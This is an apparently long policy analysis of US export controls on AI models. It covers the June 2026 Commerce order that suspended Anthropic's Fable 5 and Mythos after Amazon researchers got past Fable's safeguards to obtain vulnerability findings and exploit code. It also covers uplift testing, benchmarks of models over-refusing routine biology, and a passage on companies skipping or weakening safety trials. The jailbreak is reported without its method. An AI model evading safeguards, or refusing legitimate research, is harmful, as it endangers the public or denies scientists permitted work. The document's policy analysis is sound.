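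Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick.

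The letter required a licence before any foreign person, abroad or in the United States, could access either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. It later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

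The concern was about cyberattacks, not biology. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

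*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report, from a single source, that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. A fear of working exploit code would be a reason to control particular answers, but a fear of copying would be a reason to control access, since someone can train a rival model on a very large number of individually harmless answers.

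The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something, with immediate effect and without publishing a rule or inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

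On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, put the number of partner institutions at more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. The letter did not mention Fable, which remained unavailable.

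The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government early access to future models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes the department's decision to commitments like these. Neither the department nor Anthropic announced a capability level that had triggered the controls, or one below which they would end.

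### Weights, access or outputs

The first letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two authorities. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

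The second authority fits the order poorly. The Harvard essay calls the choice odd because the section concerns a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain what military intelligence would do with the models. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for the risk, but found no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreign person.

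A more basic question is what Anthropic would have been exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), written before the letter became public, distinguishes between controls on the model's weights, on dangerous outputs and on any access to the running model.

Weights fit most easily into export control law because they are a file that someone could copy and take away. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights alone would not explain why a customer in Toronto lost access. It would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the vulnerability.

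Control of access would explain that, but it conflicts with BIS's older position on cloud software. The Harvard essay predicts that the government will argue that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. It responds with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make access a release.

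The analogy is good but not conclusive. The essay describes recovering source code from object code as difficult and inefficient, but Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities by querying them systematically. If this technique, called distillation, works well, access to a model gives away more than object code does. That would be a reason to control bulk querying, but it would hardly justify stopping a Canadian lawyer from using the model to draft a contract.

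The reading most relevant to biology is that Commerce was controlling outputs. Rozenshtein argues that a model's answers may be "technology" if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. The answer would then be the export, so access alone would not have to count as one. But most answers contain no such information, so Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers.

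The Harvard essay accepts that this theory avoids the problem of release, because a user receives each answer, but it objects to using the theory to defend this order for two reasons. First, the letter named the two models, but not individual outputs or any controlled item that those outputs would help someone develop. Second, most of the answers that the order blocked did not exist yet in June, so foreign users had at most potential access to them, which BIS has said is not a release.

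Both arguments may be right, because Rozenshtein's concerns what Commerce could control and the essay's concerns what this letter controlled. A future order could answer the first objection by naming a type of output and the listed item it relates to. That would be fairly easy in biology, since the Commerce Control List already names the organisms and toxins. The second objection would still apply to any advance ban on a model, but it would not help the company in the opening example, whose user had already read the answer.

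In a biological case, Commerce might also use its power to require licences for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Before the letter became public, Just Security guessed that the department was relying on this power for Fable. Commerce had actually relied on section 744.22, but the weapons power would be a better fit for a model that helps people make biological weapons than section 744.22 was for Fable.

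### The lawsuit and the missing guidance

A lawsuit filed on 23 June in federal court in Washington could have settled some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and said it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the judge to vacate the order, arguing in part that the order exceeded the export control statute.

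Legion also argued that the models and their outputs were "informational materials". Congress has barred presidents from restricting such materials under a separate emergency powers law, which is behind most economic sanctions. The Harvard essay points out that the EAR has no equivalent limit, which would have made the argument hard to win. If it had succeeded, it could have protected many chatbot answers, however much they helped the reader.

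Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on any of it. An agency that lifts a control quickly may never have to defend it in court. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers, confirms that the case was dropped. Shutzer, one of those lawyers, said it had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Fouchier's case in the Netherlands ended similarly, because the appeal court found that he had his licence and so had nothing left to sue about.

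Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer authority over remote access. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it appears to have stayed. Four senators had introduced their own version in December 2025. One of them, Dave McCormick, said in a press release that the present statute "does not explicitly address remote access". Mayer Brown takes the House bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power. That reading is reasonable but not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency arguably already has.

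The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location than the item's. BIS could therefore regulate the use of a model on an American server without having to call that use a release. The definition does not require the user to be abroad, so it would seem to cover an Iranian student in Ohio who used a server in Virginia.

The bill would apply only if the Secretary of Commerce determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. It doesn't specify what evidence the Secretary would need, so either an uplift evaluation or a company's informal warning could inform the decision.

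The definition also covers only access that is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. This looks like a move away from strict liability, although it is unclear whether this state of mind must be the user's or the provider's. If it is the user's, the condition excludes almost no access, because chatbot users log in on purpose.

Under BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, a company needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries. The export is the shipment of the chips, so BIS doesn't have to decide whether using them remotely is also an export or a release. The rule also identifies customers by their headquarters, which is much easier to check than each user's nationality.

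Unlike the June letter, the November rule has a published threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power, and BIS invited comments on it for 60 days. As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have issued guidance on when a model's output is controlled.

### What an uplift test would have added

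Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding whether to control a model. A government using a capability-based approach controls a model because it can do something dangerous, while one using an incremental-risk approach does so only if the model materially expands what an adversary could already do with other tools. An uplift test with a current baseline fits the second approach. The June letter did not specify which approach the government was using, so Anthropic could not tell what evidence might change officials' minds.

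Anthropic's defence relied on incremental risk. The company tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and many weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of the exploit. In June, Anthropic said that the jailbreaks it had seen gave "no Mythos-specific uplift". Its tests had no human participants, so they were closer to a benchmark than to an uplift evaluation, but they followed the same reasoning as an uplift evaluation.

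The comparison covered only the answers in the report. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and Fable is the same model behind stronger safeguards. A more thorough jailbreak could have produced answers that no rival could match. Officials would have found almost no uplift if they had measured the reported answers, but probably a lot if they had measured the model without safeguards. A legal test would have to specify which measurement to use. The proposed test, which is applied to one answer at a time, would have favoured Anthropic.

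A published test would also have fixed the baseline in advance. Anthropic compared Fable with other models available in June 2026, but in its assessments of biological risk it compares its models with the tools of 2023. Each baseline makes sense for its purpose, but by the 2023 standard the answers in Amazon's report might have counted as substantial uplift. A measurement is unlikely to resolve a dispute if each side can choose a baseline after the dispute has begun.

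Officials could not have waited for a trial, since the order took effect within hours and lasted 18 days, whereas participants in the Active Site trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory. Hoefer thinks the case for acting early is stronger than its critics admit, because a government can't take back a capability that has spread. He also suspects that agencies will drift towards the capability-based approach because it is easier to administer than measuring incremental risk, which requires knowing what every other model in the world can do.

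A more realistic rule might let BIS impose a short control on suspicion, then require it to publish evidence of uplift or let the control lapse. Some of what this rule would need already exists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests leading models before release, sometimes without their safeguards. Hoefer argues that a published standard linking its findings to restrictions is missing. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put technical parameters for worrying models into 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. A measured level of uplift could be one of those parameters.

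Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The first criterion, "capability gain", is essentially uplift, since it measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. A single uplift figure would leave out most of the scale, because a trial gives participants the model and doesn't measure how hard it would have been for them to get past the safeguards.

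Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not have helped Anthropic identify which of its users were foreign nationals. Because the letter depended on nationality, Anthropic would still have had 90 minutes to work that out, which is the problem that made it turn off both models for everyone.

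## Effects on research and on safety testing

An uplift threshold might deter biologists who use AI models, scientists who publish, and evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. A company that can't sort its users by nationality can protect itself by refusing all of them, so a rule meant to stop foreign weapons programmes could restrict an American biologist working on a vaccine.

Biologists who use a model might never read the rule, because the model's developer would bear the liability. According to Just Security, the developer can't reliably classify answers as it sends them, broad restrictions would cripple its models, and having no controls risks breaking the law. A cautious developer would probably choose broad restrictions. Biologists would then stop asking its model about pathogens, and would either work more slowly or switch to a developer less exposed to American law.

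Scientists who publish would have less to worry about, as long as published information stayed uncontrolled. They would be most careful before publication, when they might stop showing drafts to foreign colleagues or letting foreign students work with a model's output. If the threshold took priority over the fundamental research exclusion, they might also cut their methods sections. Clear, complete methods give readers the most uplift, so the rule would penalise what other laboratories need to repeat an experiment.

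Evaluators seek out dangerous answers. To avoid liability, they could stop employing foreign experts, stop prompting models for the most sensitive details, or stop writing down and sharing what they find.

### Refusals of ordinary biology

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refused a set of 141 protein-design requests in May 2026. Each group of three requests asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a more tightly regulated organism. One model refused 0.1 percent of the requests and another 94.6 percent.

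A refusal disrupts automated work more than conversation. Some biologists now have a model run a series of design programs, and a refusal at one step stops the whole series. Models that refused more often were not reliably better at judging risk. On a standard index, Claude Opus 4.7 was 65 percent worse than earlier versions at distinguishing risky requests from harmless ones, and it was no better at detecting the riskiest requests.

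*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as in antivenom research. One invented task asked for help producing a protein whose toxicity was apparent only from the attached data. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the invented tasks, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the invented ones.

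Most of these refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had reasoned about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4 percent. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to alarming words. That would make the filters a poor guide to what export law covers, because the law doesn't depend on vocabulary. Marshall and colleagues also say that existing safeguards tend to either refuse whole areas of biology or let through too much of the most dangerous information.

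Neither benchmark shows that export control causes the refusals, since companies have their own safety reasons for caution. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American, European and Asian models, which is slight evidence against the idea that American law causes the refusals. But they tested only one European model, and the American ones split into two very different groups. The provider mattered far more, with the odds of a refusal about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the others.

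Companies now have newer models than the ones in either study, and on one of them, Fable 5, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85 percent. Nobody appears to have followed biologists after a refusal to see whether they rephrased the request, changed models or dropped the project, so the refusal rates don't show how much research the refusals prevent.

### Pathogen research after 2001

There is a longer record of how scientists responded to earlier restrictions. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 limited who could possess "select agents", which are listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, and required laboratories to register and their staff to pass a security check. These laws govern physical samples, not information, so they are only a rough guide to how scientists would respond to an uplift rule. But officials drew the original select agent list from the Australia Group's list, so it overlaps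 heavily with the export control lists.

Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reviews a study that counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. The study included *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium, for comparison. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
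|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost per paper rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The total number of papers on the regulated organisms still went up, because funding grew so much after the 2001 terrorist attacks. Morse argues that the regulations can't account for the whole rise in cost, because the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, the rising price of laboratory animals and high-containment work, or the growing share of scientists' salaries that universities charge to grants. Morse worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the select agent programme, and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, but these objections are sound.

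The study also found that new scientists entered the field after 2002, but many did not stay. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for some anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, the main concern of the possession rules. Scientists may have been avoiding more than the law required. The study did not establish whether trouble getting export licences had contributed.

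In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20 percent of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40 percent said they had spent research money on security upgrades. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select agents rather than comply. Yet in a later survey, 93.4 percent of researchers agreed that these agents should be regulated. Many also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. An uplift rule could make that worry worse, because scientists can't look up how much a paragraph would help a stranger the way they can check which organisms are in the freezer.

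### Restrictions in university contracts

The best numbers on information controls come from university contracts. *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), by COGR and AAU, two associations of research universities, reports two surveys of the same 20 institutions, each covering about six months. The universities reported 138 restrictive clauses in federally funded awards in 2003–04 and 180 in 2007. Of those 180, 91 restricted publication, 26 restricted the participation of foreign nationals, 26 mentioned export controls, and 37 imposed other limits on access or sharing.

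The universities usually negotiated, but they turned down awards in 15 instances in the first survey and 16 in the second. Negotiations often took more than a month. In several cases, graduate students could not work on the project. One university was a year into a project when the company above it in the contract announced that every publication had to carry a warning about export-controlled information.

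These losses came from the kinds of restriction that would apply if a model's output were controlled. However, the surveys counted only clauses and refused awards, so they missed research that scientists never proposed because they expected trouble. COGR and AAU were also campaigning against the clauses, and they acknowledge that part of the increase may reflect better reporting.

The surveys are nearly two decades old, and no recent equivalent for biology seems to exist. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) warns that recent government actions may narrow the protection for fundamental research when a project or collaborator poses a higher security risk. This is a law firm's warning about the direction of policy, and it does not measure what scientists have stopped doing.

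### Testing models with foreign experts

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export control already obstructs the testing of AI models for biological weapons risks. Few people have the expertise for this testing, and many are Canadian, British or European. Testers write prompts about dangerous work, record the model's answers and note how easily its safeguards fail. Any of this material may contain controlled information, and so may later work to repair the safeguards. Sharing it with a foreign colleague, even in the same office, can therefore be a deemed export.

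A first licence can take a month or more, but competition pushes companies to finish testing in a few weeks. A company can delay its release, test without the foreign experts, or include them without a licence and risk a penalty. A single round of tests might need several authorisations from two agencies for people of different nationalities.

Several existing provisions reduce the conflict. Companies often need no EAR licence for evaluators from Australia Group countries, and BIS has an exception for foreign government bodies that work with the United States or its allies on biodefence. Both agencies can also issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named recipients, so a company that tests every new model could apply once in advance. The ITAR is a bigger obstacle because it has no comparable exceptions for allies in biology. Advance authorisations also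 don't help when a company needs a particular foreign specialist at short notice.

Hiring only Americans would not remove every legal risk. The EAR forbids US persons anywhere in the world from providing, without authorisation, a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. An American tester might get a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not be a violation, because testing an AI system is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. This reading is sensible, but BIS has not confirmed it, and testers who could go to prison if it is wrong may decide not to ask the model such questions.

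There is little evidence that these rules have weakened a test. Bloomfield and colleagues don't identify any cancelled test or prosecuted evaluator. They mention a *Science* paper, written by researchers in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, on gaps in the screening of DNA orders, so at least some international projects go ahead. The clearest interruption came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models for at least two weeks. No one seems to have published an account of the safety work this delayed.

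### OpenAI's request

In September 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked the public which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied on 27 October with a letter mostly about energy, manufacturing and jobs. He also asked BIS and DDTC to provide general authorisations for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or to confirm that companies did not need them. Companies could then test their models with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy licensing process.

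The request goes further than testing, since it in effect covers "other essential testing and safety work" as well as "other sensitive domains". Lehane did not say who would vet the staff or what records a company would have to keep, so a company could claim the authorisation for much of its internal use of a model. The letter is good evidence that a leading developer saw the rules as an obstacle, but it doesn't give the number of tests the rules had delayed, and a company asking for relief has reason to stress the burden.

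Neither agency appears to have granted the request by early December 2026. The rule BIS issued in November covers chips and remote computing, and its summary does not mention safety testing. Bloomfield and colleagues want both agencies to publish guidance, guarantee response times for licence applications from evaluators, and create narrow exceptions for approved testing organisations.

### The incentive not to measure

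An uplift threshold could make matters worse, because a high result would itself have legal consequences. A developer might then be better off not running an uplift trial.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model's answers exceed the threshold. A trial costs $2 million, about as much as the one at Active Site. If the trial shows that the answers exceed the threshold, the company has to restrict the model and loses $10 million in sales. If the company skips the trial and there is a violation, the government has a 10 percent chance of detecting and proving it, in which case the company pays $50 million. Testing then costs $5 million on average (2 + 0.3 × 10), and not testing costs $1.5 million (0.3 × 0.1 × 50). Testing is cheaper only if the chance of detection is above one in three.

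A company that has to run a trial could still design a weak one. It could recruit few people, compare its model with a strong rival, stop after a day, leave the safeguards on or give participants no training. Each choice can be justified in some circumstances, so an outsider would struggle to prove bad faith. The company could even cite export control as a reason not to hire the best foreign testers.

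Companies might also publish less. Anthropic has said publicly that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Its lawyers would be much less likely to approve such a statement if it could serve as evidence that the company was exporting controlled technology.

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that liability also gives developers a reason to test. A company that may be liable for its model's answers should want to know before release what the model can produce, and under strict civil liability it can't defend itself by saying it never tested. In the example, this argument works if detection is likely. If the government or an independent group tested every major model, a developer could no longer keep a bad result hidden by skipping the trial.

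The argument is weaker for criminal penalties, which require a wilful violation. A company that released a model after seeing a high uplift result would look far more culpable than one that had never measured uplift. Legal protection for companies that test and act on the results could reduce this difference. No study seems to have measured whether the threat of export liability makes AI companies test more or less.

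### Licensing speech in advance

An uplift rule would require some people to get permission before they shared a text, which raises a question under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish two kinds. A classic prior restraint prohibits publication, and the government can justify it only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An administrative prior restraint makes people apply for approval under a set procedure, and courts are more willing to accept it.

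In the cryptography cases of the 1990s, US courts considered whether the government could require an export licence for speech. The United States treated encryption software as a military item at the time. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. He argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on academic expression. A federal district court agreed, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for him. The panel did not extend its reasoning to object code, which instructs a machine. Its decision is not binding precedent, because the full court agreed to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules.

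Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such code, but might need a licence to export an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in restricting it. In 2001, the Second Circuit took a similar approach to a program for decrypting DVDs and upheld an order against posting it.

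A laboratory method in plain English has a stronger claim to protection than either program, because it has no effect until a person reads and understands it. A file that a laboratory machine could run directly would be closer to object code. An uplift rule would apply most strictly to the texts from which readers learn the most. The government would then be restricting texts because of what they communicate, and such restrictions are usually harder to defend.

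### Whether a model's answer is speech

Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect text that people produce with a model, as they do text produced with other tools, but will not treat the model itself as a speaker with rights. Peter Salib, by contrast, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. Eugene Volokh emphasises the rights of listeners, which the Supreme Court has recognised even when the speaker was a foreign propagandist. Mark and Scher reply that having a listener does not make something speech, since people can also hear a tree fall.

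The listener argument fits export rules poorly because the propaganda case involved Americans who wanted to receive mail from abroad, whereas an export rule stops information from reaching foreigners. The Constitution doesn't protect a user in Moscow. An Iranian student in Ohio has a better claim, and so does an American user if the company responds to the rule by blocking everyone. The company could claim to be the speaker, but none of its staff wrote the model's answer or intended to say it. A scientist who reads an answer, decides it is correct and wants to send it to a foreign colleague probably has the best claim, because a person has then chosen to say it.

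A law that restricts speech also has to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids, or they will avoid lawful speech to be safe. A scientist can read the EAR's control list before speaking, but can't know a paragraph's uplift until somebody runs a trial. This makes a threshold of 10 percentage points harder to follow than the EAR's "peculiarly responsible", even though it sounds more exact. Commerce's order to Anthropic was even less clear to outsiders, and Just Security warned that private directives like this leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

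### The government's case

The government could argue that no interest is weightier than preventing a mass-casualty attack, and that export control doesn't restrict public debate because it doesn't cover published information. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), when it upheld the conviction of an engineer who had conspired to send naval technical data to China. It found that the ITAR's controls did not violate the First Amendment. The government would lose much of this defence if an uplift rule also covered published text.

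In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training or expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even about peaceful activities. A ban on technical help with a pathogen looks easier to defend, but the ban in *Holder* applied to people who knew which group they were helping, and a chatbot company usually doesn't know who its users are.

The closest precedent for restricting dangerous technical writing is from 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. The ruling supports the idea that a collection of public facts can be dangerous enough to suppress, though the Supreme Court never reviewed it. Measured uplift might have helped the government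 in such a case by giving the judge evidence beyond officials' predictions of what readers could do, but success on a harmless proxy task is far from proof of an immediate threat.

The government's position would be strongest if the rule covered only unpublished information about listed agents and applied only to exporters who knew what they were sending to a foreign person. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval system for AI models if its procedures protect applicants. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, a licensing body must decide quickly, and a court must be able to review the decision promptly. Export control is weak on court review because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual statute on challenging agencies in court. An uplift test that depended on a laboratory trial would also be slow, and a scientist could wait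 two months to find out whether she was allowed to send a paragraph to a colleague.

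## Other legal uses for uplift results

An uplift trial takes weeks and produces an average, so it suits decisions that officials make occasionally and then apply to many cases. Regulators could use trial results to help choose which kinds of information to put on a control list. A high result could trigger duties for a model's developer, such as stronger safeguards. A properly run trial could also be a condition for a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet its terms. None of these uses would require measuring the uplift of a single answer.

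### Choosing what to list

BIS could use the withholding trials described earlier to compare classes of information. Suppose a model gives novices an uplift of 20 percentage points. If filtering out troubleshooting advice for a certain technique cuts the uplift to 12 points, while filtering out background explanations of the same technique cuts it only to 19, officials have a reason to list the advice but not the explanations. Exporters would then apply the new entry as they apply existing ones, without running trials themselves.

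The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, testing ten classes on about 900 people would cost about $11 million. BIS could not repeat these tests for every new model, but a list entry applies to every exporter and can stay in force for years.

Officials who relied on uplift results alone might add basic teaching to the control list, which would burden far more students than attackers. They would have to weigh the uplift against the number of honest people who need the information, which a trial doesn't measure. Uplift results may be more useful for removing items from the list. If a large trial found that skilled people did no better with a class of controlled information than without it, BIS would have good evidence that the control was achieving little.

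### Biosecurity Data Levels

The most developed proposal for sorting biological information by what it makes possible covers the data that developers use to train AI models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides such data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The paper focuses mainly on biological models, which predict or design genetic sequences and proteins.

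| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is most of biology | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as the species they infect | Users with accredited identities |
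| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as transmissibility | Users with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", where they send their code to a secure computer that holds the data. Only results that passed a check could leave. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way.

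The levels sort data by its expected contribution to a model's dangerous capabilities, not by measured uplift in people. The supporting evidence comes from experiments on models. ESM3, a protein model, did worse on virus-related benchmarks when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, did poorly on tasks involving human viruses after its developers left out viruses that infect complex organisms. Further training on human viruses improved its predictions. These experiments withheld data from models but had no human participants, so they don't show whether a scientist could do more in a laboratory with the better model. Researchers could test that by giving two groups of scientists the same harmless task, one with a model trained on the data and the other with a version trained without it.

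Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels as hypotheses that need testing. They assume that a model learns abilities closely related to its training data, so it must train on laboratory measurements of how viruses behave to predict that behaviour well. But some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If such models keep improving, data at the lower levels could be more dangerous than the levels imply.

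The group wants Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as government-funded ones, but only for newly created data. If a pathogen was causing a significant outbreak, the Board would have to lift restrictions on data about it quickly, because public health researchers need such data most in the first weeks.

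The group criticises existing research policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", since people can disagree about the answer. Yet its own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all use the same phrase. It expects the Board to replace this wording with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Scientists could then check their data against the rules much as an exporter checks a fermenter's volume, and the Board could use uplift results as part of its evidence when revising the rules.

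The levels could also bring more data under export control. A dataset that only approved users can see is not "published" under the EAR, and scientists who accept such restrictions may lose the fundamental research exclusion, as the H5N1 researchers did. If the data also counted as technology for a listed virus, a scientist with the Board's approval might still need a licence from BIS to share it with a foreign colleague. Congress would have to decide whether to require both.

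*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, argues for data controls. How much data those controls should cover remains unsettled. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, supports tiered access but considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogen data alone would be enough to stop malicious users.

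### Capabilities of concern

A list could also name model capabilities. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, argues that evaluators should test for dangerous capabilities regardless of the pathogen. One such capability is predicting which variants of a pandemic virus would spread more easily.

Pannu and colleagues accept that lists of named organisms make rules clear and remain useful for controlling the organisms themselves, including through export control. But such lists can't anticipate new organisms, and biologists increasingly move parts of one organism into another. A rule on making bird flu more transmissible, for example, would have covered Fouchier's planned work on H7N9, which was not on the EU list.

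Pannu and colleagues would prioritize capabilities that could lead to pandemics, because toxins and diseases that don't spread between people harm a limited number of people. An export rule based on these priorities would differ sharply from the current one. The EAR controls technology for producing ricin more strictly than technology for most listed viruses, while a regulator with these priorities would probably address ricin later.

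Uplift trials can measure only some of these capabilities. They suit chatbots, because volunteers can ask a chatbot questions. A model that produces genetic sequences needs computational tests instead, and sometimes laboratory work to check whether its designs work. Making a dangerous design to test it would risk an accident, so evaluators again need harmless proxies.

### A trigger for duties on a whole model

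Most uplift trials test whole models, so their results are better suited to regulating models than to regulating individual answers. If the law regulated models this way, a government body or an independent tester would run the trial. If uplift exceeded the threshold, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards, protect the model's weights from theft, report incidents or limit access. Pannu and colleagues recommend that the threshold and the consequences be set in advance, and that developers disclose the consequences before training the model.

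A 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model to the Commerce Department if they trained it mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new rule could use computing power, which is easy to check, to determine which developers have to run an uplift trial, and then use the trial results to determine which of them have further duties.

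Uplift results could also lead to export controls. In March 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* urged the government to prepare narrow export controls on the weights of models that could substantially help someone cause a pandemic. It did not consider such controls justified for any model yet. The concern was that a developer cannot enforce its choices once the weights are public. Evo's developers had also left certain viruses out of the training data for that model, the predecessor of Evo 2, but within a month of its release someone had trained it further on data from a harmless group of viruses. Researchers at MIT removed another open model's safeguards on virology questions with about $200 of computing. An uplift trial of an open-weight model would therefore have to take place before release.

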